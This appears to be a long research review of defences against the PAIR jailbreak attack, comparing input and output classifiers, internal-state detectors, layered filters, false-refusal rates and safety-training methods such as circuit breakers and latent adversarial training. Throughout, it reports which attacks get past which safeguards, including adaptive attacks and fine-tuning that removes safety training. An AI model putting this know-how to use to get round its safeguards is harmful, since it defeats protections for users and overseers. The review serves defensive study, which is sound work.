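Erase-and-Check also needs up to 21 classifier checks for each prompt. Chao and colleagues note that some of the defences they tested increase running time substantially. More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would flag 19% of them. But the shortened versions of a prompt are so similar that the classifier should make mostly the same errors on them. Chao and colleagues found no substantial rise in refusals on their 100 harmless requests.

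### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. Their training examples come from a "constitution", a written set of rules for what content to allow and block. The 2026 revision, Constitutional Classifiers++, assesses each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more.

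*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the properties of 20 detectors, including the original Constitutional Classifiers. It describes these classifiers as resource-intensive to train and dependent on examples of jailbreaks, but also as one of only five detectors that correctly handle harmless prompts containing alarming words. The comparison does not include success rates, so it does not show what share of PAIR attacks the classifiers block.

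### Detectors that read the model's internal states

All the guards described so far check only text. A detector can instead examine what happens inside the target model as it processes a prompt. Like SafeRemind, such a detector requires access to the model itself.

GradSafe, one of the six filters Xin and colleagues tested, pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and calculates gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. For jailbreak prompts, the gradients of certain parameters follow a recognisable pattern. The share of PAIR prompts that GradSafe flagged ranged from 53% for those written for GPT-4o to 91% for those written for Mistral. Its 12% false-alarm rate and running time of about 41 seconds make it hard to use in a live service.

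Zhang and colleagues propose a detector called Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which produces a list of numbers that represents the prompt at that stage. MTK follows a prompt through the layers:

1. Collect a fixed bank of harmless prompts and plainly malicious ones, and record their representations at every layer.
2. Run the new prompt through the model and compare its representation with the bank at each layer.
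3. Record how highly the nearest harmless prompts rank among its neighbours, which gives a sequence of ranks from the first layer to the last.
4. Flag the prompt if its sequence looks unusual to an outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts.

A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours in every layer of the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, a jailbreak tends to start close to malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers, which helps it avoid a refusal. MTK checks for this shift and needs no jailbreak examples for training.

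On Llama-2-7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. The 95% figure is for jailbreaks in general, so the rate for PAIR could be higher or lower.

Zhang and colleagues also tested modified versions of GCG that were designed to evade each detector and had full access to both the detector and the model. HiddenDetect, which measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it refuses, caught almost none of these attacks, while MTK still caught 85% on Vicuna-7B. PAIR relies on the meaning of its prompts and has access only to the model's replies, so a detector that catches these attacks may not catch PAIR.

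### Eight defences at once

A service can run several defences and refuse a request if any of them flags it. *JailbreakRadar* tested this on 160 questions that developers' usage policies forbid, and averaged the results over nine models. Without a defence, the success rate was 64% for PAIR and 65% for TAP.

| Defence | PAIR | Blocked share | TAP | Blocked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 64% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
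| OpenAI moderation | 63% | 2% | 65% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 57% | 11% | 59% | 9% |
| Prompt Guard | 56% | 13% | 59% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 46% | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 37% | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 48% | 38% | 42% |
| Erase-and-Check | 33% | 48% | 35% | 46% |
| All eight together | 16% | 75% | 19% | 71% |

The eight defences reduced the success rate of every attack based on a fixed, hand-written template to zero. These included the most successful attack without a defence, a template with a random-search suffix, which had succeeded 87% of the time. *JailbreakRadar* attributes this to template attacks resembling one another and differing from normal requests, so a classifier can learn to recognise them, whereas PAIR and TAP write new, natural prompts each time. The difference was clearest with Prompt Guard, which on its own lowered the random-search attack's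 success rate from 87% to zero but PAIR's only from 64% to 56%.

Several of these results conflict with those of the other tests. Erase-and-Check blocked 48% of PAIR attacks in this test but 98% in the JailbreakBench test. In Xin and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard flagged nearly every PAIR prompt and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about half or more, but neither blocked more than 13% in this test.

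The test questions are probably a large part of the reason. Without any attack, the models tested in *JailbreakRadar* answered 42% of the 160 questions, and at least 78% in six of the 16 categories, including political activities and impersonation. Usage policies forbid these things, but a safety classifier may not classify them as harmful. Some of the 16% that survived all eight defences may therefore be questions that no filter was meant to stop, in which case PAIR's persuasion contributed little to their success. The published results do not show how the eight defences handled the plain questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

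### Why the layers do not multiply

Suppose one filter misses 20% of attacks and a second filter also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack only 4% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second filter adds nothing and 20% of attacks still get through. In general:

share that passes both = share that passes the first × share of those that also passes the second

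The last term is usually higher than the second filter's overall miss rate, because an attack that gets past one filter is more likely than average to get past another.

If the eight defences in *JailbreakRadar* failed independently, multiplying the fractions of PAIR attacks that each lets through would give the success rate against all eight together. That calculation predicts about 5%, but *JailbreakRadar* measured 16%. For TAP, it predicts 9%, compared with a measured 19%. The defences' errors are probably correlated, because three of the eight are versions of Llama Guard and several more are classifiers with a similar purpose.

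A prompt check and an answer check can miss the same attacks, even though they screen different text. In tests by Xin and colleagues on Mistral, where nearly all PAIR attacks worked, OpenAI's moderation filter missed 27% of the prompts and 22% of the answers. If the errors had been independent, 6% of exchanges would have passed both checks, but 18% did. Failed attacks, whose harmless answers should pass, can account for at most 6 percentage points of that 18%. Both checks use the same classifier and policy, so if the filter misses a topic in the prompt, it may also miss it in the answer.

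### Choosing a combination

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, searched systematically for defences that work well together. They took 15 defences at three stages: guards on the prompt, changes to the prompt, and guards that read the prompt with its answer. They discarded the configurations that most harmed ordinary answers, tested the rest against five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and then combined the best from different stages. They recommend three configurations.

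| Priority | On the prompt | Added to the prompt | On the exchange | Average blocked share | Change in usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Self-reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Usefulness | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
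| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

Usefulness here means the relative change in how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's on everyday instructions. The security configuration needs guard models totalling about 43 billion parameters, several times the size of some of the models it protects, while the low-memory configuration needs 7 billion.

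The combinations also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, in tests with 200 HarmBench requests. The security configuration blocked 100% and 96.3% of attacks respectively, and the usefulness configuration blocked 92.3% and 96.1%. Both configurations rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts that sound risky. Without a defence, the models rejected none of these prompts. The low-memory configuration rejected only 1.2%, yet it had the largest loss of usefulness on both models. The rejection rate and the loss of usefulness therefore measure different things, and neither directly estimates how many ordinary users would be refused.

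Luo and Han considered 19 attacks, but PAIR was not among them. They included its relative TAP and the persuasion attack by Zeng and colleagues, but tested both only on undefended models. For the tests with defences, they kept the attacks from each group of similar ones that did best without a defence. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, succeeded on 76% of requests on average, compared with 52% for the persuasion attack and 46% for TAP, so it was the only attack written by a language model that they tested against defences. The other four use fixed templates or ready-made suffixes, which were the easiest kinds of attack for classifiers to detect in *JailbreakRadar*. The average reduction of 94% to 97% may therefore overstate the protection against PAIR.

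CASCADE still offers some evidence about which layers add most. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner each blocked between 67% and 71% of attacks when each screened the exchange by itself. If their errors had been independent, about 3% of attacks would have got past all three, but 13% did. Adding a fourth guard lowered this by less than one percentage point. The three stages of the security configuration came much closer to independence. Multiplying the shares of attacks that got past each stage predicts that 1.9% would survive, and 2.6% did. These comparisons are rough because they multiply averages over five different attacks, but they suggest that a service gains more from different classifiers reading different text than from several classifiers reading the same answer.

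### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A filter that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests may still be too inaccurate if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests and one in 10,000 is malicious, so that 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless. If the filter detects 95% of malicious requests, it catches 95 of them but also refuses 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the requests it refuses are malicious.

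The share of refusals that are justified is:

justified share = (m × t) ÷ [m × t + (1 − m) × f]

Here m is the fraction of requests that are malicious, t is the fraction of those the filter detects, and f is the false-alarm rate. In the table, m is fixed at one in 10,000 and t at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests refused per million | Malicious requests caught | Justified share of refusals |
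|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The first row corresponds to MTK's reported operating point. The filter would refuse about one user request in 20, and nearly all of those refusals would be mistaken. Only a lower false-alarm rate would help much. Improving detection barely helps, since a filter that caught all 100 malicious requests at a 1% false-alarm rate would still be wrong in 99% of its refusals.

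Adding a second filter can raise or lower the rate of false refusals. If two filters each have an independent 1% false-alarm rate, a service that refuses when either one flags a request will refuse nearly 2% of harmless requests. A service that refuses only when both flag it will refuse 0.01%, or 100 in a million. Requiring both flags also weakens detection, since two filters that each catch 95% of malicious requests would both catch only about 90%. A service can save computation by running the second filter only on what the first one flags, as Constitutional Classifiers++ does. Shared errors again make these estimates unreliable, because both filters may flag the same harmless request, such as a question about the history of bombs.

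Most published tests are too small to measure false-alarm rates at this level. A filter that flags none of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a test would need about 3,000 harmless requests that resemble the service's real traffic, and the filter would have to flag none of them.

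## Training the model itself to resist

A developer can also change the target model's weights so that it refuses more reliably without a separate filter. Ordinary safety training was already a strong defence in the first PAIR tests. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests against Llama-2 with no added defence, compared with 39% against Vicuna protected by SmoothLLM. Later training methods go further, but they have worked less well against PAIR than against most other attacks. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful content, blocked 66% of PAIR attacks on Mistral-7B and 60% on Llama-3-8B.

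### What ordinary safety training achieved

Mazeika and colleagues note that Vicuna 1.5, the version used in the PAIR tests, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which makes it useful to compare with Meta's own Llama 2 chat models. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with models such as GPT-4, while Meta put its chat models through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people search for prompts that draw harmful answers. On HarmBench, PAIR succeeded on 53.5% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and on 9.3% against the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. At 13 billion parameters, the rates were 47.5% and 15.0%.

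Model size made little difference to PAIR's success rate. The rates against the three Llama 2 chat models, from smallest to largest, were 9.3%, 15.0% and 14.5%. Against three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model family, they were 50.2%, 46.0% and 46.3%.

Chao and colleagues also took the prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4 and tried them on other models. They worked 71% of the time on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2. Both models received the same prompts, so the gap does not come from PAIR finding better prompts for one of them.

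Safety training may not fully explain PAIR's low success rates against Llama-2 and Claude. The PAIR tests used each model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), and Llama-2's default prompt stresses safety. Claude's results are even harder to interpret because, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, Anthropic's service included filters they could not switch off. Safety training also did not outperform every filter, since PAIR never succeeded against Erase-and-Check in a static test on Vicuna.

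### Shallow safety alignment

Safety training can produce a refusal that depends almost entirely on its first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They compared safety-trained models with the untrained base models behind them by measuring, at each position k of a harmful answer y to a request x,

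divergence at k = D_KL[ p_trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ]

The divergence D_KL is zero when the trained model and the base model make identical predictions for the next token, and it grows as their predictions move further apart. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, an open Google model, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model predicts its continuation much as the base model would.

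A second experiment did the opposite. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started each answer with an apology and a refusal. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

Qi and colleagues suggest that training produces this shortcut because people who write example answers don't begin with harmful advice and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model itself writes, has the same gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

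To supply the missing examples, they took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2 to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its normal behaviour.

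| Test on Llama-2-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This comparison does not include PAIR, and the benefit against PAIR could be smaller. A model that can stop partway through an answer has a second chance to refuse a persuasive prompt, but only if it recognises the content as harmful. PAIR's fictional or professional settings make the harm harder to recognise throughout the answer.

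Models newer than those in that study still have the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety alignment as shallow, and trains the model to write an assessment and a decision before its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) recovers a refusal late in an answer by inserting into the text, as the model writes it, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. It finds that the model's internal state at those markers clearly separates harmful from harmless answers.

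Later fine-tuning can also undo any of this training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a similar test, the rate stayed at 4.6% when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose this limit on its customers, but nobody can impose it on people who download the weights.

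### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse the attacks that work. Chao and colleagues propose using PAIR to generate training data, but the best-documented early method used GCG.

That method is Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats three steps:

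1. Take eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
2. Adjust the weights to make the attack's target opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, to keep the model useful.

The loss in the second step is −log(1 − p(target opening | prompt)) − log p(refusal | prompt). Every 50 steps, R2D2 replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The table compares the finished model with Zephyr-7B, a similar model without refusal training.

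| Attack on HarmBench | Zephyr-7B | With R2D2 | Blocked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

R2D2 protected the model well against GCG, the attack it trained on, and against several others, but barely against the two in which a language model rewrites the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to the difference between those two attacks and GCG, and suggest training on several kinds of attack at once. The training loss may also contribute, because it makes one specific opening less likely, and a PAIR prompt can succeed with an answer that begins differently.

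### Latent adversarial training

Instead of searching for attack prompts, latent adversarial training disturbs the numbers inside the model that represent a prompt. The hope is that one internal disturbance can stand in for many different prompts, including kinds that nobody has written yet. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add a disturbance δ to the model's internal state at four layers and choose it to minimise

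attack loss = −log p(harmful answer | x, δ) − log(1 − p(refusal | x, δ)), with the size of δ at most ε

The limit ε keeps the disturbance from simply destroying the prompt. With δ in place, they then adjust the model's weights to minimise the mirror image:

defence loss = −log p(refusal | x, δ) − log(1 − p(harmful answer | x, δ))

The training data consist of harmful requests that Mistral-7B generated from AdvBench examples, each paired with a harmful answer from Zephyr and a refusal from Llama-2. Another loss term penalises changes in the model's answers to harmless requests. The complete method also perturbs the input token embeddings.

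On Llama-3-8B, this lowered PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 3.3%, a blocked share of 63%, and GCG's from 19.7% to 0.9%. Training on the same requests and refusals without any disturbance made the model refuse every plain harmful request, but PAIR's success rate rose to 14.3%. Some of that rise may be chance, but the result shows that a model can learn to refuse plain requests without learning to refuse persuasive ones.

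The low starting rate limits what this result can show. Before the training, PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time, hardly more than the 8.6% for plain requests, so persuasion added almost nothing. The rates also depend on the judge. These came from an automated grader using StrongREJECT, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers it marked as jailbreaks were false positives. HarmBench's far more lenient judge put PAIR's success rate on the untreated model at 54%, though the researchers report that the methods ranked in broadly the same order under both judges.

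### Circuit breakers

R2D2 and latent adversarial training both teach the model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, try to make it unable to continue a harmful answer, however the answer began. Their method, representation rerouting, compares the model's internal states h before and after training:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos[h_before(harmful text), h_after(harmful text)])

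retain loss = ‖h_before(harmless text) − h_after(harmless text)‖

The cosine is 1 when two internal states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so the first loss pushes the processing of harmful text away from its old course. The second keeps everything else in place. At step t of T, the training minimises

total loss = α × (1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α × (t/2T) × retain loss

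Circuit-breaker training begins with the rerouting loss alone and ends by weighting the rerouting and retain losses equally. When the circuit breaker works, the model gives an incoherent answer or refuses.

The harmful training set contains synthetic harmful answers. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues removed the matching requests, because the model would otherwise refuse and never enter the harmful state that the training is meant to reroute. The harmless set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that models tend to refuse wrongly and, for Llama-3, some proper refusals.

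| HarmBench test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| TAP prompts from another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

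Averaged over all the attacks, circuit breakers lowered the success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3. With circuit breakers in place, PAIR succeeded more often than any other attack on Mistral. On Llama-3, only two attacks succeeded more often than PAIR, and both change the model's internal numbers, which an outside user of a closed model cannot do. Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on internal states, reduced PAIR's success rate to 0%.

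Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler use of the same idea, in which they left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier to monitor the model's internal state at every token of the answer. The classifier reduced the success rate of the TAP prompts on Mistral to 26.2%, compared with 17.5% for circuit breakers, at about the same rate of false refusals. This was an easy test because neither the attack nor the prompts were adapted to the classifier.

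These results do not show whether latent adversarial training or circuit breakers work better against PAIR. Before any extra training, the two papers report PAIR success rates on Llama-3-8B of 8.9%, 18.7% and 54%, even though the last two figures both come from HarmBench's judge. The baselines vary too much for the small gap between blocked shares of 63% and 60% to favour either method.

### Training the model to reason about its rules

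Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about explicit safety principles before it answers. The training changes the model's weights, whereas SafeRemind inserts reminders while a model is thinking. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the effect of jailbreaks on such reasoning as an open question.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested the method on two small open models, which learned the reasoning from larger DeepSeek models. PAIR ran against the trained models directly, with up to eight rounds of refinement on a subset of AdvBench. On Qwen 2.5 7B, its success rate was 68% after ordinary instruction tuning and 18% after deliberative alignment, a relative reduction of 74%. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell from 88% to 68%, a relative reduction of only 23%. The smaller model may reason too poorly to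 benefit as much, though the two models also had different teachers.

Related methods have even lower reported attack success rates. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards a model during training for safe reasoning that a program can check, and compares the resulting model with three other safety-trained reasoning models on AdvBench. PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests against the new model, 4% against TARS, 6% against RealSafe-R1 and 16% against STAR-1. The comparison doesn't include a model without safety training, so it doesn't show what share of otherwise successful attacks the training blocks. If it used the common 50-request subset, the new model and TARS differ by one request.

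*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies models whose own reasoning leads them to answer harmful requests after training on harmless reasoning problems. About 50 examples of safety reasoning were enough to lower their attack success rate without hurting their reasoning scores, though this result did not come from PAIR attacks. The models' reasoning still contained some attempts to justify harmful answers.

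### Comparing results on recent models

PAIR's success rate depends on the attacker model, so a figure for a recent target means little unless the reader knows which attacker was used. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) therefore reports a separate rate for each pairing of attacker and target, using the first 50 HarmBench requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B to attack Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B. Results from such a small attacker are a poor guide to what a much stronger model could do with PAIR.

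Tests on commercial models can also understate PAIR's success if they reuse prompts written to attack a different model. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and check it before replying, and compares it with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, among others. One of its sets of PAIR prompts came from attacks on GPT-4o-mini, so PAIR had not adapted those prompts to the other models. In tests by Chao and colleagues, prompts that had worked on Vicuna succeeded 27% of the time on GPT-4, while PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests when it attacked GPT-4 directly.

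The rates of 2% to 18% for safety-reasoning models come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026. These rates show that the training can work, but they aren't an estimate of how well the commercial systems would resist attacks.

### Does the training only teach the tested attacks?

R2D2 partly supports this objection, since its protection weakened as attacks became less like GCG. Zou and colleagues reply that training with circuit breakers uses no attacks. The method acts on the harmful answer, which every attack has to produce. PAIR's success rate fell on both models, which supports their argument.

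However, not everything in their test was new to the model. They chose the training settings using saved attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on one category of harm at a time, and protection was strongest in that category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The method may therefore generalise better to new attacks than to new kinds of harm.

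Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed and tested circuit breakers only for single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), an automated attack that escalates over several turns succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers.

### False refusals

Training a model to refuse more can make it refuse harmless requests too. Llama-2, which resisted PAIR well, also refused most of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

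The newer methods appear to reduce the model's usefulness less. After latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones, down from 100%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which would miss unhelpful answers that were worded differently.

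Circuit breakers barely changed scores on standard tests such as MT-Bench, where Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. But on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, false refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. The increase on Llama-3 would mean 40,000 more refusals per million harmless requests.

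## What happens when PAIR attacks the defended system

PAIR usually does better when it attacks the defended system directly than when researchers replay prompts it found earlier, though the size of the difference varies. On Vicuna, the share of attacks SmoothLLM blocked fell from 54% to 37% in one comparison, and the refusal rate of a detector called Gradient Cuff fell by almost half. DoubtProbe, a defence from June 2026, held PAIR to a 10% success rate, but that test used a small attacker model from 2023.

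### What a static test leaves out

An adaptive test lets PAIR respond to the defence's refusals and gives it new attempts. If a static test replays one saved prompt per request, the defence only has to stop that prompt. In an adaptive test with PAIR's usual budget, the defence may have to stop 90 different prompts for the same request.

Chao and colleagues write that PAIR "critically relies" on the exchange between attacker and target, but most of its jailbreaks come early, which suggests that the extra attempts may matter more. The attacker model may also learn little from a defended system's replies. When a filter blocks a prompt, the attacker often receives only a standard refusal that doesn't indicate what triggered it.

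Many of the headline results come from static tests, in which the attack does not adapt to the defence. These include SmoothLLM's 48% blocked share on GPT-4, Erase-and-Check's attack success rates of at most 2% and SafeRemind's 72% reduction. Robey and colleagues call an adaptive attack the "gold standard" for testing a defence, but they used GCG for theirs, not PAIR. Ordinary safety training has faced an adaptive test with PAIR, which attacked Llama-2 itself. The 4% success rate there already reflects PAIR's attempts to get around the training.

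### Static and adaptive results compared

The success rate alone can hide the effect of an adaptive attack. When Ji and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was almost the same in the adaptive and non-adaptive tests. But the adaptive attack succeeded less often without the defence, so the share of attacks that SmoothLLM blocked fell from 54% to 37%. Lin and colleagues found a smaller fall, from 47% to 39%. Both adaptive figures support the claim that early defences blocked under half of the attacks, at least on Vicuna.

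*Gradient Cuff* (2024) reports a larger effect. Its detector estimates how much the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly, and rejects prompts for which the change is large. On Vicuna-7B, it refused 69.4% of ordinary PAIR prompts but only 35.6% of those from a version of PAIR adapted to the detector. The share of prompts that got through more than doubled, from 31% to 64%, although the paper calls the reductions from adaptive attacks mild. Some prompts that got through may still have failed to produce a harmful answer. SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter did even worse against the adapted attack.

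Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, ran PAIR for up to 20 rounds against a defence that adjusts the model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this state as tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The defence, CC-Delta, works in three steps:

1. Compare the features for the words of a harmful request on its own with those for the same words inside a jailbreak prompt.
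2. Select the features that shift consistently across many such pairs.
3. While the model is answering, push those features back towards their values for the plain request.

When the settings are fixed, the last step takes very little computation because it amounts to adding one precomputed list of numbers to the model's internal state.

Assogba and colleagues selected CC-Delta's features using five hand-written templates and no PAIR prompts. On all four models, CC-Delta still balanced safety and usefulness better against PAIR than a similar method without the autoencoder. It could also reach much higher safety than OpenAI's moderation filter, which did not fully stop PAIR. The main drawback was that the models followed ordinary instructions less well. Safety here is one minus the average StrongREJECT score, which reflects how harmful the answers were, so the results do not show what share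 of attacks was blocked.

### One forbidden topic

A single narrow rule should be easier to enforce than a long usage policy. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by forbidding only help with making a bomb. People judged the answers and counted one as a jailbreak only if it gave accurate and specific details well beyond an encyclopedia's summary. The researchers avoided automated judges because a defence that used the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score.

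The researchers combined 31 starting prompts with 25 versions of the objective, for a total of 775 attempts. Each attempt ran for five rounds, or ten against their own classifier. The attacker model, GPT-4o, received both the target's replies and scores from classifiers.

PAIR got forbidden help from six of the seven commercial models. All seven had ordinary safety training and no added filter. The rate was highest on GPT-4o, at 2.06%, and zero on Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o had resisted all 321 saved jailbreaks in a static test, so it would have looked secure on that test alone.

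These rates are much lower than PAIR's usual success rates, partly because the standard for harm was so strict. They also seem to have been calculated differently. The rate for Claude 3 Opus was 0.03%, which is less than one in 775, so Wang and colleagues may have divided by the number of individual prompts or extrapolated from a sample. They graded only ten suspicious answers per model by hand.

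Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse jailbreaks. PAIR drew 338 suspicious answers from the original model but only one from the three new versions together, and that one was a false alarm. They do not find this surprising, because PAIR's prompts resemble the jailbreaks in the training data. A different, hand-written prompt still worked on the new versions 10% to 60% of the time.

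To test the classifiers, Wang and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it caught every successful jailbreak they had found, then measured what share of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions it would refuse at that setting. They considered a classifier broken if it would refuse more than 5%.

| Classifier | Ordinary instructions refused in order to stop PAIR | Highest figure for any other attack |
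|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 5.83% | 38.26% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 6.45% | 36.52% |
| HarmBench classifier, Mistral | 0.35% | 100% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | 0.25% | 65.09% |
| HarmBench classifier, GPT-4o | 0% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues' transcript classifier | 0.12% | 100% |

PAIR broke only Llama Guard 2, and barely did so. It may have found more jailbreaks than the table shows, because the search used another classifier to recognise harmful answers and would have missed any that fooled both classifiers.

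The transcript classifier uses GPT-4o to work through a checklist about the prompt and the answer. It withstood thousands of PAIR attacks, and the most suspicious answers it let through were harmless by the study's standard. Its 100% in the last column comes from a single hand-written jailbreak among the 321 saved ones. The classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust and could stop that prompt only by refusing everything. This scoring is harsh for a single failure, but every defence in the study failed against at least one type of attack.

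### DoubtProbe

In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report one of the few tests of PAIR against a complete defensive system. DoubtProbe runs two checks on each prompt and blocks any prompt that fails either one. In the structural check, a language model turns the prompt into an outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone and compares the result with the original. If important content is missing from the rebuilt version, the original may contain something hidden. In the semantic check, a language model judges directly whether the prompt is harmful.

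In the paper's main tests, which were static, DoubtProbe lowered the success rate of 82 saved PAIR prompts on Qwen2.5-72B from 45.1% to 4.9%, a relative reduction of 89%. The semantic check alone also lowered the rate to 4.9%, while the structural check alone left it at 34.2%. PAIR's fluent prompts change little when rebuilt, so the structural check has little to detect. One prompt that passed both checks presented its request as a scene in a thriller. DoubtProbe refused about 2% of harmless prompts and added 5% to the response time.

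In the adaptive test, PAIR attacked the full system with 100 JailbreakBench requests. For each request, it ran 20 conversations of five rounds each, for up to 100 queries. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. The official version of PAIR counts only a 10 as a success, and Kim and colleagues also describe PAIR as refining its prompts until the score reaches 10. No answer scored 10, so Yin and colleagues counted scores of 9 or more, which gave a success rate of 10%.

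The DoubtProbe paper explains that the scoring instructions are vague about the middle of the scale, and that the answers the researchers read with a score of 9 already contained harmful content. Lowering the threshold makes DoubtProbe look worse, so it does not suggest an attempt to flatter the result. But the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores, and they read only representative answers. The 0% figure is the appropriate one for comparing DoubtProbe with a defence whose test required a 10. With 100 requests, the 95% interval is about 5% to 18% for the lower threshold and 0% to 4% for the official one.

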